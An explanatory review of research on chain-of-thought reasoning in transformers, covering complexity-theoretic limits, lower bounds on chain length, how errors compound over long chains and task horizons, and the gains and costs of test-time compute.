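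The construction uses an idealised transformer. Each attention head spreads its attention evenly over only the highest-scoring positions. A position can't attend to itself, the normalisation between layers is slightly more general than usual, and numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. The upper limits in the table don't depend on the unusual attention or normalisation.

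Li and colleagues reached a similar result with constant precision by simulating circuits instead. Each written token is the output of one gate, so a chain of $T$ tokens can reproduce any circuit with $T$ gates, however deep. As they put it, writing a token back to the input "resets the 'depth'" of the intermediate result to zero. Their theorem allows a different transformer for every input length, and the transformer's positional encodings store the circuit's wiring.

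They also showed why very short chains add almost nothing. If each token can be 0 or 1, there are only $2^T$ possible chains of length $T$, and for $T = \log_2 n$ that is just $n$ chains. A circuit of constant depth can try all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. So a logarithmic number of steps doesn't take the transformer out of TC0, or out of AC0 if precision is constant. (Their proof for TC0 requires a simple fixed-point number format.)

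*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) extends this to machine learning in general, arguing that progress on many important problems requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation. The paper calls a problem inherently serial if no circuit of polynomial size can solve it at a depth that grows only as a power of $\log n$. One example is a row of cells that repeatedly change according to their neighbours' values. Under some rules, the only known way to get row 1,000 is to compute the 999 rows before it. The five-object shuffle is not inherently serial by this definition, because combining instructions in pairs takes only $\log n$ rounds, though Li and colleagues use the phrase more loosely.

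The hypothesis assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial, which is widely believed but unproven. Liu and colleagues also note that it concerns the worst case, and that a parallel method might solve most practical instances or approximate them well enough. If the hypothesis is right, a majority vote over many short chains can't replace one long chain on inherently serial problems, which is an argument for longer chains. Liu and colleagues list chain of thought among the methods that can solve these problems.

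In the Tower of Hanoi, choosing the next move from the current position is easy, and the theorems imply that some transformer could write out the whole solution one move at a time. They therefore don't support a ceiling at eight disks. The models Apple tested failed at that size because of the parameters that training had given them. The theorems do imply that no chain of polynomial length can solve a problem outside P, but the same limit applies to ordinary programs that run in polynomial time.

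### What a finite window changes

People often summarise these results by calling transformers Turing-complete, meaning they can compute anything a computer can. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends the result to the form of attention real models use. These proofs allow the chain to grow without limit, but a real model has a context window of perhaps a million tokens.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of the proofs describe a family of ever larger models rather than a single one. In their analysis, what one fixed model can compute depends on the program that decides which text to keep in the window. If the program replaces old text with a summary, as coding assistants do when a session gets long, the system's memory stays constant however long the input is. If it keeps the overflow in a queue, feeding the model from the front and adding new tokens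 at the back, memory grows in proportion to the input. If it can run Python, the system is Turing-complete regardless of the transformer. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) also reports that a single model with fixed precision cannot do simple arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length.

A transformer with a finite context window isn't Turing-complete in the strict sense, but neither is a laptop, because its memory is also finite. The practical question is how much memory a task needs. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that the window has to grow only with the memory a computation uses, not with its running time. For example, the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, the full list would be about ten times too long for a million-token window. But the solver needs only the current positions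 of the disks and which kind of move comes next, so it can discard the old moves.

### How short a chain can be

The theorems so far show that a transformer can solve a problem given enough steps. Proving a lower bound on the number of steps a problem needs requires stronger assumptions about how a transformer handles information.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that parity needs a chain at least proportional to the length of the input, assuming that each attention head takes information from only the highest-scoring position. The proof first fixes some of the input bits in a way that draws the attention heads to them, so that each activation in the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, one can then fix all the bits that affect any written token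 and still have some left over. The model gives the same answer whatever those leftover bits are, but flipping any one of them changes the parity, so some of its answers must be wrong.

The same approach shows that the chain must grow at least in proportion to input size for finding the middle digit of a product, the median of a list and graph reachability, which is like checking whether a list of one-way flights connects one city to another. Amiri and colleagues also found chains that come close to these minimums. Long multiplication takes about $N^2$ steps for $N$-digit numbers, but a method based on the Fourier transform takes about $N \log N$. Replacing the steps with dots is impractical for parity in this model, because the number of dots would have to grow faster than any power of the input length.

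*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on communication inside the network. If the text is split in two at any point, the network can use all of the second part to produce the next token, but only a few bits of summary about the first part and a few individual tokens from it that attention selects. The summary can't depend on anything after the split.

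Tomlinson and colleagues prove that three problems then need a number of tokens at least proportional to the length of the input. The problems are majority (whether a string has more 1s than 0s), graph reachability, and triplet matching (whether a list contains two numbers whose sum with the last number is a multiple of a given number). A summary of $a$ bits can take only $2^a$ values, so among more than $2^a$ different first parts of an input, two must have the same summary. They construct such a pair with decoy tokens that also absorb the attention, and a second part for which the correct answers differ. If the chain is too short, the model writes the same tokens in both cases and gets one of them wrong.

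These bounds depend heavily on the assumptions. Parity needs a long chain with single-position attention but not in the communication model, where a one-bit summary is enough. Majority needs a long chain in the communication model, yet a transformer with $\log n$ bits of precision can solve it in one pass by averaging the input. So the proofs alone don't establish how many tokens GPT-5.2 needs to compare the number of 1s and 0s.

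Tomlinson and colleagues therefore ran the three problems on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with sizes from 5 to 101 and 500 instances at each size. With reasoning off or at its minimum, accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at every effort level, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the input. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and triplet problems, but its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75%.

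A model may write more on larger inputs without needing to. A second experiment tested the need more directly by turning off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and instructing it to reason in a set number of words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy, but 200 words gave near-perfect results even at size 101. The model therefore needed a minimum amount of written reasoning on these tasks, but far less than it used when no length was set.

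If the tokens needed grow in proportion to the input, larger problems require more tokens, but that doesn't explain a collapse in accuracy while most of the token budget is unused. Some problems also need far fewer tokens. For example, Tomlinson and colleagues' construction writes only $k$ tokens to follow $k$ links through a list of $n$ entries, each of which gives the position of the next, however long the list is.

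GPT-5.2 did badly on the majority task in the second experiment because it often refused to count digit by digit or jumped straight to a wrong total. Tomlinson and colleagues think it probably does count when its hidden reasoning is on.

### Expressible but not learned

The positive theorems all show that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Some transformers can compute parity in one pass, for example, but in experiments, training rarely produces one that works on long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to the answer's dependence on every bit. Slight changes ruin parameter settings that compute such a function, and gradual training tends not to settle on them. If the model writes out the running parity after each bit, each token depends only on the previous result and one new bit, and the difficulty largely goes away.

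Written steps let a transformer solve problems outside TC0, but this ability may not carry over to chains longer than those in training. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied an idealised learner that picks the simplest transformer consistent with all the chains it has seen. Assuming a finite vocabulary and standard ways of encoding positions, they proved that for any problem outside TC0, no training length guarantees that the learner will succeed on longer chains.

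The trouble lies in the lookups that the imitation of a Turing machine requires. The transformer has to address arbitrary positions on the tape, and it has to find the most recent record among many for the same position. Neither skill extends dependably to longer texts. Kraus and colleagues propose a fix for each. To make addressing easier, they give every tape cell its own label, which they call a signpost token. To avoid searching for the latest record, they write down each change together with the old value:

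```
values only:    c7 = 1    c7 = 0    c7 = 1
changes:        c7: 0→1   c7: 1→0   c7: 0→1
```

In the first log, the current value of cell c7 depends on which entry came last, but in the second, the order doesn't matter. If the cell started at 0 and the log records two changes to 1 and one change to 0, it now holds 1. The transformer only has to count, which it can learn to do at any length. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealised learner can generalise to longer inputs on any computable problem, using a chain whose length is proportional to the Turing machine's running time.

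They tested this by training networks with 25 million parameters on inputs up to length 30 and testing them on inputs up to length 60. On parity, recording changes gave good results at twice the training length, where an ordinary chain failed. On the five-object shuffle, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and the combination did better. Signposts also helped three existing open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters when the prompt included examples that used ordinary numbers as labels.

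The remedy is easier to apply to a shuffle than to a legal argument, where it isn't clear what the cells would be. An unlimited vocabulary is also impossible, but Kraus and colleagues point out that a model with a window of $N$ tokens needs only about $N/2$ signposts. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* instead gets generalisation to longer inputs from a special way of encoding positions. According to Kraus and colleagues, nobody has yet used this encoding to train a language model. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that ordinary gradient-based training can achieve such generalisation on a permutation task, but like the signpost method, it needs a growing set of labels for the steps.

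The barrier therefore depends on how a model writes its steps and encodes positions, both of which developers can change. The length at which a particular trained model starts to fail depends on how often it gets a single step wrong and whether that error rate rises as the chain grows. The theorem does not give this length.

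## How errors build up over a long chain

The simplest account of why long chains fail assumes that a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and that a single mistake ruins the answer. A chain of $T$ steps is then free of errors with probability $p^T$, which shrinks exponentially as the chain grows. This argument doesn't depend on any theory of transformers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it at a New York University debate in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" refers to writing one token at a time.) Later that year, in *Faith and Fate*, Nouha Dziri and colleagues made a similar argument about tasks that chain many operations together, such as multiplying long numbers.

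### Horizon length

The formula also gives the horizon length. If $H_s$ is the number of steps after which the chance of a faultless chain has dropped to $s$, then $p^{H_s} = s$, and taking logarithms gives

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $p$ close to 1, $\ln p$ is about $-(1-p)$, so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the per-step error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

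| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite conclusion from this formula to LeCun's. On a test of single steps, improving from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, and improving again to 99.99% adds less than a tenth of a point, yet each improvement makes the horizon ten times longer. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to level off while the length of the tasks a model can finish keeps growing exponentially. The formula doesn't show whether developers can keep cutting the error rate, so by itself it supports neither pessimism nor optimism. It does show that requiring higher reliability greatly shortens the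 horizon. A model that gets through 693 steps half the time can get through only 10 if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

The formula assumes that $p$ is the same at every step and that the model never repairs a mistake. Mistakes don't have to be independent, as long as $p$ is the chance of getting the next step right when all earlier steps were right.

LeCun's argument assumes that a model cannot undo its mistakes, which looks doubtful for reasoning models. The argument applies an error rate to each token, and DeepSeek's model wrote thousands of tokens per problem while solving 77.9% of the 2024 AIME. If a typical chain had 5,000 tokens and no mistake could be undone, fewer than one token in 20,000 could have been a mistake. Mistakes may be that rare, but the model may also correct some of them. A model that corrects nine out of ten mistakes has a tenth of the effective error rate, so it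 can write a chain ten times as long with the same accuracy.

### A constant rate and the Tower of Hanoi

Results from Shojaee and colleagues at Apple allow a rough check of the other assumption. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking, made its first mistake before move 50 when the Tower of Hanoi had 12 disks. Suppose half of its attempts had failed by move 50. Then $p$ would be about 0.986, and the model would finish the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 65% of the time. But it solved that puzzle almost every time. A model with a 65% success rate would get 24 or more out of 25 right only about three times in 10,000.

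The paper doesn't specify whether its typical failure points are medians or means, but treating 50 as a mean makes the fit slightly worse. Using the appendix's figure of about 40 moves for eight disks, which would imply a 58% success rate on 31 moves, also makes the fit slightly worse. The appendix doesn't link that figure to a particular model, though, so the comparison among Claude's own results is safer.

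If the model was following the shortest solution, its error rate must depend on the size of the puzzle, and not only on how many moves the model has made. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins by moving the top ten disks to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the ten-disk solution. Yet the model got through more than 100 of these moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with 12. A rate that depended only on position could not explain that difference, even if it was tiny for the first 31 moves and then climbed. The drop in thinking near the point of collapse is one possible explanation, since a model that works less carefully on a big puzzle could make a mistake earlier.

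A small, constant error rate per move is enough to explain DeepSeek-R1's collapse on the nine-disk puzzles. It solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.67% per move. At that rate it would solve about 3% of the nine-disk puzzles, and the observed figure was near zero.

### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues designed a simple task to measure execution without planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of many five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "river" is 12 and "chair" is −40, then "river" followed by "chair" should give totals of 12 and then −28. The model needs no outside knowledge, and it doesn't have to plan because each turn supplies the next word.

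The group first tested open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without thinking. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although both could do a single step, and the gain from size didn't seem to shrink as models grew. The group did not try to fit a law to that trend because it had at most four sizes per family.

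The error rate per turn also rose over the run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An early mistake therefore didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy could plausibly have fallen because the text was getting longer or because the model was seeing its own mistakes in it. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues filled the earlier turns with answers, a chosen fraction of which were wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100.

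With a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But when the history contained mistakes, accuracy fell in all these models, and fell further as the share of mistakes rose. The group calls this self-conditioning. It probably happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why size didn't help.

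Self-conditioning makes a model more likely to slip again after its first mistake, when it might otherwise have recovered. It can't explain when the first mistake comes, because there are no earlier mistakes to imitate, and it doesn't change the horizon as the formula defines it. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in published records of failed agent runs, in which models searched websites or carried out household tasks in a text simulation. They estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled it, depending on the benchmark. These figures are only indicative, because they rest on a reading of other researchers' notes about what went wrong.

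Thinking removed the effect in the reasoning models the group tested. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps did not remove it. Reinforcement learning may have made the difference, because it rewards correct answers rather than likely continuations. There could also be a simpler explanation, since the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns and the models' new thinking did not refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary models also improved when the group removed old turns from the text.

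This experiment does not show that reasoning models are immune to their own mistakes. The planted mistakes were in the answers to earlier turns. The experiment did not test mistakes that a model makes partway through one long chain of thought, which stay in its context as it continues. It also covered only one family of thinking models.

### Two thousand steps at once

Sinha and colleagues then gave models a list of words in one turn and searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, handled at most six words. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, handled over 100.

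| Model, with thinking | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Error rate per step this would imply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The right-hand column is calculated with the constant-rate formula. By this formula, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet would differ in accuracy per step by only about 0.04 percentage points, too little for an ordinary test of single additions to detect. These rates reflect accuracy after any corrections, because a model could recheck its work while thinking and only the final total counted.

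Addition is also an unusually easy test, because a model can add the numbers in any order, or in groups that it checks separately. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, where the order matters. Without written steps, no model could multiply even two matrices. As with addition, thinking let models complete much longer chains.

### The Deterministic Horizon

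*The Deterministic Horizon*, which put the limit at 19 to 31 steps, replaces the constant error rate with one that grows along the chain. Guo, Wu and Yiu take the chance of a mistake at step $d$, after a correct history, to be

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + g\,d$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the starting rate and $g$ is the increase per step. Adding up the rates over $m$ steps gives an upper limit on the chance that all of them are right:

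$$P(m \text{ correct steps}) \le \exp\left(-\epsilon_0 m - \frac{g\,m(m+1)}{2}\right)$$

Because of the squared term, accuracy falls faster than exponentially. In the group's fit for GPT-4o, the error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The limit on accuracy then falls to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with 35 if the rate stayed at 2%. It falls to 95% between two and three steps. At 30 steps the formula gives about 35%, and GPT-4o scored 34%, but this is not an independent test because the group fitted the formula's numbers to the same curve.

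In the main task, the model has to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. The number of steps is the fewest swaps needed, which is three for sorting 3 1 4 2 5. The task requires little planning, because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the list one step closer to the goal. The difficulty is in keeping track of the order, and the most common problem in the failed attempts the group examined was a misplaced item.

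A rising error rate accounts for 89% of the variation in GPT-4o's results, compared with 71% for a constant rate. But the harder puzzles also have longer lists, because eight items can never need more than 28 swaps. A higher error rate on a 40-step puzzle could therefore come from tracking 16 items rather than from being far into the chain. Guo, Wu and Yiu acknowledge this overlap and point to other tasks where models had similar horizons, such as following a simple machine with a fixed number of states. Those results support the horizons more than the claim that errors become more likely with each step.

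The group attributes the rise in errors to attention spreading more thinly as the chain grows, which makes the model read the current state less precisely. In open models, attention did spread out with each step. But the group calculated that the measured spreading accounts for only about a tenth of the increase in errors, and the rest would have to come from a quantity that nobody measured.

The fine-tuning experiment is the main evidence that training can't fix this. Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest possible length. On puzzles of up to ten steps, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 92.7%, so failures nearly halved. On puzzles of 21 to 30 steps, it rose only from 27.7% to 29.3%. If training had halved the error rate at every step, accuracy on those longer puzzles would have risen to roughly 50%.

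This experiment used one small model, and the group says that larger models and datasets are needed to tell a lack of capacity from a lack of data. The worked solutions contained no mistakes, so the model had no examples of recovering from one, and the group did not try reinforcement learning. The horizon also rose with model size, from 20 steps for the 8-billion-parameter Llama to 28 for a 70-billion-parameter one. A curve in which the horizon grows by about 45% for each tenfold increase in parameters fits the four open models as well as the group's preferred curve does, so this looks more like diminishing returns than a fixed limit.

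Guo, Wu and Yiu ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort and describe the horizons they measured as lower bounds. They also limited visible output to 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest attempts, and did not record how often this happened for each model. Oddly, Llama-3.3-70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o (28 steps against 22) but a lower score on puzzles of more than 20 steps. Both results can be correct only if Llama's accuracy drops very steeply after its horizon.

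In a lay summary for the ICML conference, Guo, Wu and Yiu go further than they do in their paper, writing that models get less accurate "as their step-by-step explanations get longer" and that harder training does not fix the problem. But the experiments lengthened the puzzles themselves. When the group kept the puzzles the same and encouraged models to reason for longer, accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

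### Why one horizon is 22 and another 2,176

The two papers' headline figures differ by a factor of 70 to 115, but the actual gap is larger because Sinha and colleagues required 80% accuracy. At that threshold, the rising-error formula gives only about nine steps for GPT-4o.

Both tests included DeepSeek-R1, though perhaps not the same release, so its results help separate the effect of the task from that of the model. It added more than 100 numbers at 80% accuracy but managed only 29 swaps at 50%. The task and differences in set-up therefore account for a more than threefold difference in length. The model has to keep track of only one number when adding, but when swapping it has to choose each swap and keep the order of up to 16 items exactly right.

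The rest of the gap comes from differences between the models. On the addition task alone, GPT-5 completed about 20 times as many steps as DeepSeek-R1, which came out in the same year. Guo, Wu and Yiu did not test GPT-5, and many of the models they did test, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the Llama models, aren't reasoning models. The range of 19 to 31 describes how those models did on that family of tasks under those settings, and it isn't a constant that applies to newer ones.

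### Chains of equalities

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which even the bookkeeping is simple. The model sees a list of equalities between variables, such as $a_3 = a_{17}$ and $a_{17} = a_{40}$, and has to say whether two given variables are equal. The depth of a question is the length of the shortest chain of equalities connecting those two variables.

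Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong 4.4% of the time when a single statement settled the question, about 58% at depth two and about 85% at depth three. Guessing on a yes-or-no question would be wrong half the time, so the last figure is much worse than chance, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as close to random. To be wrong that often, the model must be answering "no" almost whenever it doesn't see a direct statement, and consistently applying a bad rule has little to do with errors building up.

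DeepSeek-R1 did far better, with an error rate of about 0.04% at depth three and 0.78% at depth seven. Zheng and colleagues attribute this nearly twentyfold increase to errors multiplying along the chain, but a constant error rate per step would produce a much smaller one. When errors are this rare, the chance of at least one grows almost in proportion to the number of steps, so going from three steps to seven should raise it from 0.04% to only about 0.09%.

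So either each step gets harder as the chain grows, or deep questions are harder for another reason. The second explanation is quite likely here, because long chains occur mostly when there are just enough statements to link many variables loosely, and the model must then search many branches that lead nowhere. The shortest chain may have seven links while the search takes dozens of steps. The low error rates are also hard to measure precisely, since 0.04% is one mistake in 2,500 questions.

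With 144 variables, the highest error rate at any density of statements was about 3.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 1% for both the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and for GPT-5-mini. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless blame "intrinsic architectural limitations" for the failures, but one of their experiments points towards training instead. DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking made consistently fewer mistakes when the prompt described the same problem as finding connected parts of a graph. Rewording a question doesn't change the architecture, but it may bring the question closer to the model's training examples.

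### Half-lives

Outside puzzles, it is often impossible to count steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) instead used the time a task takes a person. He found that a constant chance of failure per human-minute explained the success rates well on a set of software and research tasks assembled by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Each model then has a half-life. A model with a half-life of one hour completes half of the one-hour tasks, a quarter of the two-hour tasks and an eighth of the three-hour tasks. This is $p^T$ with minutes in place of steps. Ord suggested that longer tasks consist of more subtasks, and that failing any one of them can cause the whole task to fail.

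A constant rate makes a prediction that is easy to check: the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time should be 3.1 times shorter than the length at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it is four to six times shorter. Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

in which $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$ and $s$ sets the time scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if $\kappa$ is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. METR's ratio of four to six corresponds to values of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, so the two results agree.

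In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted the correction. Models succeed more often than the half-life predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

This can be compatible with the experiments in which errors become more frequent along the chain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that a set of different tasks can't show how the risk changes within any one of them. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. In the first minute, the average risk is 5.5%. After 30 minutes, most attempts at the riskier tasks have failed, and the average risk among the surviving attempts is about 1.5%. The average has fallen by nearly three quarters, although the risk in each task has stayed the same. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his original analysis.

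Mixing tasks with different constant risks can only make the average risk fall, so it can't explain a rising error rate. The rate can rise only if later steps are riskier or if longer problems are harder at every step, as problems with more disks or longer lists may be. The running-sum experiment with a corrected history comes closest to separating these explanations, because every step is equally hard and only its position changes. In that experiment, the smaller models got worse by turn 100, but the largest hardly did.

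## What longer thinking gains and costs

Reasoning models became much better at mathematics by writing more steps, even though each extra step can introduce an error. Extra steps can divide a problem into easier pieces, leave room for a check, or allow a second attempt after the first has failed. Whether these benefits outweigh the added risk depends on the task, the model, and what made the model write more.

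### The price of another point

In OpenAI's chart for o1, as *Scaling inference* describes it, accuracy on the AIME rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of test-time compute. If $C$ is the compute and $b$ the number of points gained per doubling, then

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\log_2 C$$

and each further point multiplies the compute by $2^{1/b}$.

The o1 model scored 74% with one answer per problem and 83% with a vote over 64, a gain of nine points over six doublings of compute, or 1.5 points per doubling. If each doubling added the same amount, each point multiplied the compute by about 1.6. Going from 74% to 75% then took a little over half an answer's worth of extra compute, and going from 82% to 83% took about 24 answers' worth. The gain per doubling must eventually shrink, because a vote settles on the model's most frequent answer, and on some problems that answer is wrong.

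A benchmark score can rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the token budget even if each task flips from failure to success at one particular budget. This happens if the benchmark has as many tasks that need 10,000 to 100,000 tokens as tasks that need 100,000 to a million, and so on. A straight line therefore doesn't mean that each task gradually becomes more likely to be solved, and its slope depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the model. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the smallest number of tokens with which any agent had solved each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks. That number rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a bigger budget brings longer tasks within reach.

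The other early result in favour of test-time compute compared it with model size. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) let a model either revise its answers or search among candidate steps with a learned scorer, and chose the method based on the problem's difficulty. This way, a model could match or beat one 14 times larger, as *Test-Time Compute Scaling* recounts. That held for problems the smaller model could already solve some of the time, but on the hardest ones, Snell and colleagues found that compute was better spent training a larger model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also cautions that such gains depend on the task and on how the system searches and verifies.

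### One long chain or many short ones

A budget of 100,000 tokens allows one chain of that length or ten chains of 10,000. If a short chain solves a problem 20% of the time, and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten succeeds 89% of the time. Brown and colleagues (2024) found that this probability, called pass@k, grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude. But a user who gets ten answers still has to work out which one is right.

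Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), in *Inference Scaling fLaws*, worked out what happens when the verifier is imperfect. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct and $f$ the chance that a wrong attempt passes the check, and suppose that correct attempts always pass. If the model keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted answer is correct is

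$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p$ at 20% and $f$ at 5%, 83% of the answers that pass are correct, and more attempts can't raise that share. With $p$ at 2%, it is only 29%. Weaker models have a lower $p$, and on two sets of short programming problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that they also wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests. They concluded that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, the best number of attempts can be below ten.

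The ceiling comes from the verifier, so it doesn't apply to problems with a perfect check, such as proofs in a formal language. Many everyday tasks have no such check. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that they often failed to commit to a correct answer even when it was among their own attempts. The paper calls this a verification gap and identifies it as the main limit on parallel attempts. Performance on single long attempts levelled off, which is a separate problem.

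A single long chain can also contain many attempts. *e3* (Setlur, Yang et al., 2025) analyses a model that guesses, checks the guess and stops when the guess is right. If each guess independently fails with probability $q$, the chance that all $k$ guesses fail is $q^k$, just as with $k$ separate chains. If the model can't tell a good guess from a bad one, further guesses don't help, whether they are in one chain or several. The long chain has an advantage when a later attempt can build on an earlier one, or when the problem is inherently serial and short chains can't finish it.

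*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used runs by six models from Anthropic and OpenAI to compare ways of dividing the same total inference budget. Parallel attempts helped most on medical conversations and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, where the model simply answers. They helped least on tasks such as software engineering, where the model works in a computer environment that keeps its files and settings. Each new attempt starts from a clean environment, so the model probably has to repeat much of its exploration. Letting a model submit repeatedly within one attempt improved results on all the benchmarks.

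### When more thinking lowers the score

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, on 60 AIME problems with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. Both were most accurate at 12,000 tokens and less accurate with larger budgets. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points, so the results are better evidence that accuracy peaks in these models than of exactly where it peaks.

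Other experiments make the model keep thinking when it would otherwise stop. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) suppressed the marker that ends the thinking and appended the word "Wait" until the chain reached a minimum length. Accuracy did not keep rising with that minimum on any of its models or datasets. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) applied up to eight such extensions to the thinking of a 7-billion-parameter model. Performance held up better through six extensions in a version trained to make progress in each stretch of thinking than in the alternatives, but it dipped at eight. A version trained on its own successful solutions got worse throughout.

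The forcing experiments show that these models can't use thinking imposed on them, but they are weaker evidence about long chains that a model produces without being forced. Adding "Wait" after a correct solution may lead the model to treat the solution as wrong, since in training the word often came before a correction. Differently trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model also reacted differently, which suggests that length alone doesn't determine the damage.

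Simply comparing long and short chains has the opposite weakness. Models write more and fail more often on harder problems, so wrong answers would tend to be longer even if length did no harm.

Aryo Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models became less accurate when allowed to reason for longer. One question was how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious. The answer is two, but Claude models became more likely to use the irrelevant probability in their calculations as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distraction better, but tended to apply an elaborate known solution when a simple question resembled a famous problem. In another task, models had to predict students' grades from data about their lives. With more reasoning, some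 relied less on hours of study, a good predictor, and more on less relevant features. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues chose these tasks to expose the effect, so their results show that it exists in capable models of 2025 but not how common it is. It may still matter in ordinary use. McFadyen and colleagues limited each model call to 16,000 reasoning tokens because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there.

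A model can also write at length without fully developing any one idea. Yue Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking, where the model drops a promising approach after a few lines and starts another. When they made words that signal a change of approach less probable, accuracy improved without retraining. Whether a given number of tokens is too many or too few therefore depends on how the model uses them. The drop in effort near the point of collapse in the Apple puzzles is a different problem, because those chains got shorter.

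Wu and colleagues, in *When More Is Less*, found that accuracy rose and then fell as chains of thought got longer. The best length increased with task difficulty and decreased with model capability, so the best length for a weak model is a poor guide to the best for a strong one.

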